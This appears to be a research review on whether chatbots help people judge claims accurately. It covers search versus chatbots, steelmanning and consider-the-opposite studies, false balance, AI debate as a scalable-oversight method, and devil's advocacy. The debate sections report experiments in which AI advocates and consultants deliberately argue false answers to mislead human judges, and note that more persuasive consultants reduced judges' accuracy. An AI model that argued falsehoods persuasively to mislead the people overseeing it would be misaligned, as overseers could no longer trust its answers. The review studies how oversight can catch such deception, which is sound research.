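Trials so far have found little difference in what people learn straight away when they research political questions with a chatbot or a search engine, though chatbot users might learn less if searching builds skills that an assistant doesn't. Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people in Britain research two political topics, such as immigration or climate change, with one or the other. Researching a topic widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by an estimated 0.26 in the study's statistical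 model, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

The trial found no sign of a difference between chatbots and search, but its results are too imprecise to establish the researchers' conclusion that chatbots work as well as search. The plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, which extends well beyond the 0.05 on either side of zero that they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. A true difference of 0.13 would be half the benefit of doing the research at all.

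Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, compared chatbots with search engines on questions that depend largely on values, such as whether students should wear uniforms or whether more people should become vegetarian. These questions have no correct answers to score against, so the researchers counted the new arguments that participants could list afterwards and graded their reasoning by how coherently they justified their own position and how many perspectives they mentioned. Among the 194 participants, those who used a chatbot averaged 2.77 new arguments and 2.82 out of 4 for reasoning, compared with 2.58 and 2.85 for those who used a search engine. Neither difference was significant. About two-thirds of each group didn't change their opinion at all.

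Many participants probably already knew the main arguments in these familiar debates, which left less room for either tool to help. The trial was also designed to detect only moderate effects. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen point to a far larger set of studies by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. Neither of the two newer trials retested participants after a delay.

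### Where source-tracing breaks down

Poor sources are the most obvious problem, but real and relevant links can also mislead if they lead back to the same study. For example, some reviews of cloth masks draw on the same Vietnamese trial. An assistant should point out when its sources aren't independent and admit when it can't find a good one.

Lack of time is harder to fix. Churina and colleagues interviewed eight people, many of whom gave up on checking a claim by themselves within five minutes, out of frustration or fatigue. The Self-search group may have learned the most, but it rated its follow-up session 3.5 out of 5, well below any other session in the trial. An accurate verdict is more useful than six links to someone with half a minute to spare, though a professional fact-checker may want only the links.

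Sources are also of limited use when people disagree about whom to trust. Lateral reading compares a source with what reputable outsiders say about it, so the reader has to accept some outsiders as reputable. Althea's source-checking tool uses ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which won't persuade anyone who thinks the raters are biased. Citations also seem to raise trust less on contested questions. In Li and Aral's experiment, links didn't significantly raise trust in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes or vaccines, though they did for answers about inflation and about AI replacing jobs. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, likewise found that naming sources increased trust in answers to factual and technical questions, but that people largely ignored sources when the questions were subjective.

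An assistant can avoid part of this disagreement by showing the original document instead of someone's judgment of it. Two people who trust different newspapers can still read the same court ruling or table of measurements. One participant in the Althea trial asked for this: "I want it to fetch the documents so I can read them." This works for disputes about what a document contains, but it helps less with disputes over values or over whether the people who took the measurements were honest.

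## Steelmanning: the strongest case for the other side

Good sources are of limited use to people who look only for ones they agree with. People tend to think of a few reasons for the view they already hold and then stop, so they judge a claim on a lopsided sample of arguments. A steelman can correct that sample. Someone who knows that surgical-mask material filters better than cotton, but has never thought about leaks, will learn more from one argument about fit than from another study of filters.

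Steelmanning the other side only helps if the arguments a person has considered were tilted against that side. Someone who has already weighed leaks against filtration, and then reads a persuasive page about leaks, may end up with a less balanced sample of arguments. Most experiments on steelmanning can't detect this harm, because they measure how far people move towards the other side and not whether they should have moved.

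### "Consider the opposite"

Psychologists worked on this problem long before chatbots existed. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, students read one study suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. As Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, recount, the students thought the study that agreed with them was better designed, and reported that their convictions had grown stronger. (Some later researchers who measured attitudes directly, instead of asking people how much they had changed, did not find the strengthening.)

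Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, then looked for a remedy for the bias, which they attributed to a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 people, one on how people assimilate new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their first impressions of someone's personality. They prompted participants to consider the opposite either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. The second method is closer to what a steelmanning assistant does. For research evidence, the instruction meant asking oneself whether one would have thought as well of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion, according to Axt and To (2024) in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* For comparison, some participants were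 told to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

In both experiments, asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. This is likely because "be fair" gives people no procedure to follow, and people who judge evidence unfairly usually believe they are already being fair. It's hard to explain the result by participants wanting to please the researchers, since the instruction to be fair hinted more openly at what the researchers wanted.

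Axt and To review many later successes, some of which did measure accuracy. People who listed reasons why their answers to trivia questions might be wrong became less overconfident. In another study, people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano and then gave the estimate of an imagined person who disagreed with them. Averaging the two estimates made their answers more accurate, and it helped more than averaging their own estimate with that of an imagined person who agreed.

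Why this works is less clear. People may compromise between two possibilities, or feel less certain and move towards the middle of the scale, or judge each outcome by how easily they can imagine it. The first two explanations should worry anyone designing an assistant, because moving towards the middle helps only people who were overconfident. Suppose a steelman takes someone from 90% to 70% confidence. If they are right about 70% of such claims, their expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21, but if they are right about 90%, it worsens from 0.09 to 0.13.

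The opposing possibility also has to be believable. In one study that Axt and To describe, people saw evidence that a taste for risk was unrelated to success as a firefighter, and then explained why the two might be linked. Those who also explained an alternative, such as why there might be no link, judged the evidence more accurately. In a follow-up, explaining an alternative that people found implausible did not improve their accuracy.

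### Too many counterarguments

Asking people for ten opposing reasons can make hindsight bias worse, even if asking for one reduces it. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Most also read who had won, then estimated how likely they would have thought that outcome if they hadn't known it.

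| What the students did | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 48% |
| Learned who won | 58% |
| Learned who won and listed 2 ways the war could have gone differently | 54% |
| Learned who won and tried to list 10 | 68% |

The rise from 48% to 58% is ordinary hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew it all along. Listing two alternatives may have reduced the bias slightly, though the difference could be due to chance. Trying to list ten doubled the bias. The students who tried to list ten produced nearly nine on average, so they had far more contrary thoughts than those who listed two, but they found the task much harder. Sanna and colleagues argue that the students took this difficulty as evidence that there weren't many ways the war could have gone differently. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation with experiments on a college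 football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing 12 alternatives backfired there too, unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

In *Setting People Straight*, Schwarz (2007) argues that most debiasing techniques assume people will judge better if they think hard enough about the right things, and that this assumption is sometimes wrong. The evidence comes from small experiments on hindsight, not on disputed claims. Still, an assistant that asks a user for ten objections could leave the user more confident than before. Asking for one or two is safer, and supplying the objections itself is probably safer too.

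### Reading a steelman and writing one

An assistant can write the opposing case itself or ask the user to write it. Reading the case takes the user less effort and doesn't depend on what they already know. Writing it might influence them more, since people may find their own arguments more convincing than a stranger's.

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compared writing opposing arguments with reading supplied ones. Participants first read about a study and then learned that the researchers had invented it. Some then had to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, with one example to help them, while others received three such arguments and spent time thinking about them. The supplied arguments worked at least as well. People seem to need more than a retraction. In the follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction*,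 504 of 876 participants shifted their opinions after reading misinformation, and 364 of those 504 still held a shifted opinion after the retraction.

Political opinions may work differently, because people have more material of their own to draw on. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) tested a demanding exercise in which a person argues for a position they reject and tries to convince judges that they sincerely hold it. The 203 participants, mostly students, argued for their own side or the opposite one on issues such as abortion law. Some only wrote a statement, while others prepared arguments and then debated another participant in an anonymous chat. Part of their pay or course credit depended on arguing better than their opponent and appearing authentic.

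People who argued for the other side shifted their views towards it, and much of the shift remained at a follow-up two to six weeks later. The changes below are in standard deviations.

| | Opinion, straight after | Opinion, at follow-up | Warmth towards opponents, straight after | Warmth, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the other side | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Debated for the other side | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

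People who wrote in favour of their own side barely changed. Gamba and colleagues conclude that writing has a larger immediate effect and that debating produces lasting warmth, but the evidence is weak. Only 52 people were in the writing groups, and they took part in later sessions instead of being randomly assigned. Among the debaters, those who argued for the other side did not become significantly warmer than those who argued for their own. People the judges found convincing changed no more than people they didn't, so the benefit may come from preparing the case rather than from arguing it well.

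A larger experiment with a chatbot found the opposite of what this would predict. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, randomly assigned 469 Americans to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as voting by post. A GPT-5.1 chatbot always argued against the side the person had to defend. The researchers expected people who argued against their own view to become less polarised, as students do in classroom debates. But people who argued for their own view moved further towards the other side, by 0.20 standard deviations, and their feelings about the two sides also became closer, by 0.21.

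The result makes sense given what each group read. People who defended their own view spent about 16 minutes reading and answering a fluent case for the other side. People who argued against their own view had to write that case themselves, while reading the chatbot's fluent defense of what they already believed. The experiment therefore didn't compare reading a steelman with writing one under equal conditions.

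This could explain why Gamba's participants moved further when they wrote alone than when someone argued back. Zhu's experiment, in which another 58 people wrote essays without a chatbot, is consistent with this. Among people arguing against their own view, those who faced the chatbot reported understanding the other side less well than the essay writers did. People arguing against their own view also had better results with a collaborative chatbot than with a combative one. An assistant that asks a user to write the opposing case should probably help improve the draft instead of attacking it.

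Writing may have a slower benefit. During the two weeks after the first session, people who had argued against their own view became slightly more inclined in general to consider other perspectives. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research. They had not planned the analysis, about a third of participants dropped out between sessions, and only ten essay writers were left for comparison. Also, 17.3% of the people assigned to argue against their own view never did so, which probably made the task's effects look smaller than they are.

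### Do strong opposing arguments entrench people?

A common worry about steelmanning is that people who hear a good argument against a cherished belief will hold that belief more strongly. Velez and Liu tested this where it seemed most likely to happen, on political issues people cared deeply about. In five experiments, they asked Americans to name such an issue, and a version of GPT-3 wrote arguments against each person's position. In the first experiment, participants' average certainty was 97 out of 100 before they read the arguments.

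Brief, neutral counterarguments either changed nothing or made people slightly less certain. In the third experiment, a passionate but civil paragraph lowered people's agreement with their own position by about half a point on a seven-point scale. People argued back, but they didn't become more extreme. In the first experiment, 25% of their responses to counterarguments were disparaging, compared with 9% of their responses to arguments for their own side.

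In the fourth experiment, the model was told to use emotionally charged language to attack what the person had said. A supporter of free public universities, for instance, read that the idea was absurd and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. People who read these attacks became more willing to defend their position publicly and to make sacrifices for it. The fifth experiment compared the civil and hostile tones directly. Civil arguments made people less willing to defend their position, whereas hostile ones did not and also made people more extreme. Hostility, rather than the strength of the opposing case, therefore seems to entrench people.

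Tone matters less when it stops short of abuse. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel had 1,035 Americans talk with chatbots. Two of the chatbots argued against the participant's most extreme view, on an issue such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One argued bluntly, while the other acknowledged the participant's points and asked questions. A control chatbot talked about firefighters. In the pooled results of two experiments, both opposing chatbots made views less extreme than the control did, by 0.27–0.28 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between them. The first experiment alone had not shown a significant effect.

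The friendlier style did change how people felt about those who disagreed with them, and it left them more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge and to talk to opponents again. Some of this difference may be because the blunt chatbot made people's attitudes worse. In the first experiment, a chatbot that acknowledged people's points but asked no such questions left them clearly warmer towards opponents than the blunt chatbot did, but no warmer than the chat about firefighters did.

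### Less polarised, but more accurate?

Most of these studies measure polarisation or openness, not accuracy. Hruschka and Appel define extremity as distance from the middle of the scale, so any move towards the middle counts as an improvement. This measure is reasonable for views on the size of the federal budget, where they think more compromise would help. They add that reducing polarisation is the wrong goal when one side's position is racist or otherwise at odds with a democratic constitution. It is also the wrong goal when one side is factually right, because a person who is certain that vaccines don't cause autism does not judge better by becoming unsure.

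People can become less polarised without changing their position on an issue. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 11% more when the chatbot posed as an opponent who agreed with them than when it posed as a fellow partisan who agreed. Compared with that same fellow partisan who agreed, one who disagreed shrank the gap by about 7% more, mainly because people liked their own party less. Their positions on the issue didn't change, and nearly all of the differences had gone a month later.

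Deliberative polls offer somewhat better evidence about judgment. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them a briefing on each side's arguments, and bring them together for moderated discussions and questions to competing experts. Then they survey everyone again. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe a long weekend in 2019 when more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues. Compared with a control group, participants became much less polarised in their policy views and in their feelings about the other party. Organisers often quiz participants on relevant facts as well, and scores usually rise. However, participants read the briefing, talk to strangers and hear from experts within a few days, so the results don't show how a balanced briefing would affect someone who simply read it alone.

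The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, moves the opposing case from the briefing to the conclusion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024):

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question of policy.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one that would do best in a vote.
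4. The members criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

Across the experiments, with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' views also converged. The successful statements gave weight to dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. This takes some of the same skill as steelmanning, since a minority won't endorse a statement that caricatures its view. But the system selects statements that people will endorse, and a group can agree on something false, so it suits questions of value better than questions of fact.

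### False balance

The most serious objection to steelmanning is that a strong case for a false claim can mislead people. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory using only accurate statements, it still made people believe the theory more. A steelman of a conspiracy theory is much the same, except that the assistant says it is arguing one side.

Presenting the two sides together can still mislead readers, because equal space suggests equal support. Journalists call this false balance. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave 327 people news articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read claims both for and against a link were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided.

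The usual reply is that an assistant can state the weight of evidence alongside the steelman. For the claim that surgical masks are useless, it could give the argument that they leak, then add that leaks are a reason to improve the fit, not to go without a mask, and that the measurements clearly favour wearing one.

Telling readers how many experts take each side is more honest than giving them the argument alone, but it may not fully work. Koehler (2016) tested a version of this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* All participants saw exactly how many experts took each side of various economic or environmental questions, and some also read a comment from an expert on each side. The comments made people worse at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were split. People seem to give more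 weight to a vivid argument than to the number of experts who believe it.

The reply about masks explains why the opposing argument fails instead of only counting experts. That may protect readers better, but none of the experiments described here compared an AI's steelman with and without such an explanation by scoring how accurately people judged true and false claims. Until an experiment does, an assistant asked about a settled claim has good reason to give its verdict first and to answer the opposing case immediately after stating it. On an unsettled claim, it can give both cases at length and say how far the evidence favours either. On a question of value, there is no overall weight of evidence to report.

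## Two AI advocates arguing opposite sides

In a debate, a second AI argues for the opposite answer and tries to expose the first AI's mistakes, whereas a steelman leaves readers to find an argument's weaknesses themselves. In most experiments with people, two opposing advocates misled participants less often than a single advocate who was wrong half the time, which is a much easier baseline to beat than an accurate fact-check.

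### How a debate works

In the version that Rahman and colleagues tested, the person who decides is called the judge, and a session runs as follows:

1. The judge reads a claim, answers "true" or "false", and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. One AI argues that the claim is true, and another argues that it is false.
3. The judge responds, and may question either advocate, ask for clarification or point out a problem.
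4. This repeats until there have been three rounds, for opening arguments, rebuttals and closing arguments.
5. The judge answers again, with a new confidence rating and a written reason.

The rules vary between experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge decide when to end the debate, but slightly lowered the judge's score for each extra round.

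Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They argued that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an advocate for a false claim has to keep its story consistent while an equally able opponent looks for flaws. The opponent also has a reason to supply what the first advocate leaves out, which makes it harder to mislead the judge with true but selective statements.

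Debate only works under certain conditions. The advocate for the true answer has to find the refutation of the other side's argument, and the judge has to keep the debate going long enough to hear it and be able to understand it. The judge also needs some way to check facts, since otherwise an advocate could answer a real finding with an invented one. One of the two answers also has to be right. If the question is whether a city should require masks on buses, neither advocate has the advantage of defending the truth, so the more skilful one may win. The experiments described here all used questions with known answers.

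### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 Americans as judges. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The researchers compared debate, in which GPT-4o played both advocates, with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong and the judge questions it. Each procedure produced 448 usable sessions of about 11 minutes.

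| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Correct, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Correct, sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.266 → 0.335 |
| Sessions with a harmful reversal, mainstream judges | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Judges ended up 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Debate helped both groups about equally, raising accuracy by about 7 points. The groups differed in how they responded to the lone consultant, who made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical ones more accurate, but this difference was not statistically significant.

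Someone who gave every claim a 50% chance of being true would have a Brier score of 0.25. The judges' confidence ratings scored worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

Debate helped mainly by protecting correct judgments. When mainstream judges were right at first, they switched to the wrong answer about 13% of the time after debate and 36% after consultancy. Debate did not correct significantly more wrong judgments than consultancy, whatever the judge's initial confidence. Judges who were confidently wrong at first switched to the right answer in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

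Part of debate's advantage may come from the experiment's design. All the judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their initial accuracy was only about 2 points higher, so they didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. The experiment also had no group that judged the claims twice without help.

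### Compared with an adviser that is usually right

The consultant was wrong about half the time by design. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which uses the same comparison with AI judges, explains that this error rate simulates a worst case for training on human feedback, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. That makes sense for testing whether people can supervise an untrustworthy AI. But for someone choosing between a debate and an ordinary fact-check, the fact-check would usually be right far more than half the time.

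Rahman and colleagues also report how judges did when the consultant was right and when it was wrong:

| Consultant's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Overall, judges finished with the correct answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong, having started at about 61% in both cases. If *a* is the share of claims on which the consultant is right, its judges' expected accuracy is:

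> *a* × 84% + (1 − *a*) × 37%

Judges would score about 70% with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time, the same as with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 79%. The estimate assumes that people would respond the same way to an adviser with a better record. They would probably trust it more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. An honest fact-checker could also admit uncertainty, which this consultant could not.

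The preliminary study by Recchia and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. Participants chatted with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments did help when the AI was wrong. Participants who read both sides generally moved less towards the AI's answer, which gave them worse Brier scores because that answer was usually right.

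This was a limited form of debate, with one argument per side and no rebuttals. But Recchia and colleagues point out that *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found something similar with AI judges. Adding an opponent made the judges more accurate when the main AI was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Debate therefore seems most worthwhile when there is good reason to doubt the main AI, and less so for routine questions it nearly always gets right.

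### Debates about unfamiliar science

In the most recent experiment, each person judged only one debate, so practice could not affect the results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. One debate set the true statement that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s against the false statement that the government had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants had to choose between the statements without looking anything up.

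Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate, with 19 correcting a wrong answer and four abandoning a right one. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant, with 16 correcting a wrong answer and 18 abandoning a right one. Yet people's confidence rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than after debate, from 58 to 68.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates debate's benefit, because that group happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would give. Another 232 people, in two groups, read debates before discussing them. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one group and 4 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is a more believable estimate. The final gap of 9 points between the original debate and consultancy groups could also be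 due to chance, because the groups were small. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy. In the group whose members talked only to one another, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. It is also unclear whether people learned anything they could apply to other claims. Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a different claim on the same subject. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

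### Why earlier experiments disagree

Early tests with human judges found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people questions about long stories, mostly science fiction, that they had only 90 seconds to search. Short quotations from the story improved accuracy, but adding written arguments for the two possible answers did not. The researchers suspected that the arguments needed to respond to each other, but in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), adding rebuttals and allowing five minutes per judgment didn't help either.

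Michael and colleagues then used similar questions but hid the story from the judges. The debaters, most of them from a university debating team, had read it and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. This time debate beat consultancy when the debaters were human, but there was no detectable difference when they were GPT-4. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a clear benefit from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges with no help scored 60%.

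| Experiment | Debaters | What judges could check | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one argument each | People | The story, for 90 seconds | No gain | Story and quotations |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | People | The story, for 5 minutes | 72% | 75% (story and quotations) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
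| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Only the arguments | 70% | 60% (consultancy) |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Only the arguments | 58% | 49% (consultancy) |

Hiding the story probably explains much of the change. Judges who can't see the story depend on the debaters for all their information, whereas those who can search it themselves lose reading time to the arguments. That accounts for debate's advantage over no help, but not over consultancy, since consultants supplied quotations too. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than the debaters did. The problem was that consultants left out key evidence. In 52% of the wrong judgments after human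 consultancy, the judge had failed to get such evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can produce it.

Verified quotations probably matter as well. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent an alternative version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The COVID-19 judges were in roughly that position, because they could not open the sources that the advocates cited, and the researchers had deliberately given the advocates both misinformation and reliable articles to cite. Accuracy was lower in both experiments without verified quotations, although the questions were also very different.

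The advocates' skill affects both debate and consultancy. GPT-4's debates were weak because it often repeated quotations and responded poorly to its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing as a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges still chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was a person. Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looked safer than it would with a more persuasive model.

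When Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasiveness directly, more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If people respond the same way, debate's advantage over consultancy should grow as models improve. But according to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped AI judges only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

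The judges in the most successful experiments were also unusually well prepared. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the best 21, while many of the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were experienced debaters who also took turns arguing. But a quarter of the wrong judgments in that experiment's human debates came when judges stopped after one round, before either side could rebut the other. Someone settling an argument on their phone would probably stop early more often. Judge quality can't fully explain these experiments' success, though, because researchers also selected the best judges for the two-turn experiment and found no benefit.

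Judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or only read a finished transcript. An assistant could therefore show users a complete debate, with rebuttals, so that they don't have to run it themselves.

### AI judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with copies of GPT-4o, each given a persona based on a real participant's background and COVID-19 beliefs. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

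The personas made the model more accurate but didn't bring its judgments closer to those of the people it was imitating. With debate, persona-based judges agreed with the corresponding person 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the model without a persona. Their higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how those people would judge. GPT-4o may also have learned in training whether some of these claims were true.

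Results with other AI judges are mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false background beliefs, most came close to human accuracy but did not exceed it. Without added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A debate format that helps one AI judge may not help another, and is even less certain to help people.

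## Devil's advocacy in individual and group decisions

A devil's advocate argues the side of a debate that the user or group doesn't already hold. In experiments with committees and teams, an assigned critic has mostly worked better than no opposition, but less well than a colleague who really disagrees. AI devil's advocates have had mixed results so far.

Groups often settle quickly on what most members initially preferred. An objection could improve the decision by prolonging the discussion until someone mentions a fact the others didn't know. It can also make disagreement feel more acceptable. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger frees the others even if the challenger is wrong.

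Nemeth doesn't recommend feigned dissent, though, because nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. An assigned critic has no view to defend or give up, and the group may treat the objections as a formality. The role can also be unpleasant to play. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which advocates worried about whether the group would still accept them. Giving the job to an AI removes that worry, but the objections may still seem insincere.

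Only some of this applies to one person talking to a chatbot. The chatbot may know relevant facts that the user doesn't, but there is no majority to break up or colleagues to encourage to speak.

### Management experiments

Management researchers have compared devil's advocacy with two other ways of reaching a decision. A devil's advocate criticises one plan and need not offer another. In dialectical inquiry, people develop two conflicting positions and debate them. In the consensus approach, group members talk until they agree.

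Earlier experiments had found that groups made better strategic decisions with devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than with consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason by comparing each group's work with its members' individual work. Groups that used either method made significantly better recommendations than their average member and based them on better assumptions, but consensus groups did not. Comparison with the average member is a fairly weak test, since a group could also pass it by finding its best member and copying that person's answer.

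Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise more than 20 years of studies in which both techniques worked better than taking an expert's advice without structured conflict. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, likewise cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Schwenk as evidence that contrived dissent raises the quality of group decisions. However, strategic plans can't be marked right or wrong, so "quality" here is closer to a rating than to a count of correct answers.

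It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer than those using dialectical inquiry. Both techniques seem to become more effective with experience, as Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) found in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* when they followed middle managers over repeated decisions. People often find it odd at first to argue for something they don't believe.

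Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that every member of a group in these experiments typically received the same information. The benefit may therefore have come from individuals making better use of the information they already had, much as they do when told to consider the opposite. Older studies support this explanation, because people working alone also made better decisions after reading a devil's advocate's written critique. These findings are encouraging for chatbots, which usually advise one person at a time, but they don't show whether an advocate helps a group pool what its members know.

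### Real dissenters and assigned ones

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes how Nemeth's team tested whether sincerity matters by keeping the arguments the same and changing only the reason for making them. Each participant joined a group of four to discuss how much compensation someone should receive, and read the other members' arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others also favoured a low sum. The remaining member, person B, either agreed or argued for a high sum. When B disagreed, some participants believed this was B's true opinion, and others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

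Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for their original view, instead of thinking more broadly, as people tend to do after real dissent. Since B's arguments were identical, the difference must have come from what participants believed about B.

One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth and colleagues tested this in 2001 with three kinds of advocate: one the group knew privately agreed with the assigned position, one they knew disagreed, and one whose view they didn't know. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. A real dissenter helped more than any of the advocates, even the one known to believe the argument, so insincerity can't be the whole problem. Perhaps people don't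 feel they need to answer an objection from someone who was assigned to object. But the study still didn't measure whether people correctly judged a claim to be true or false.

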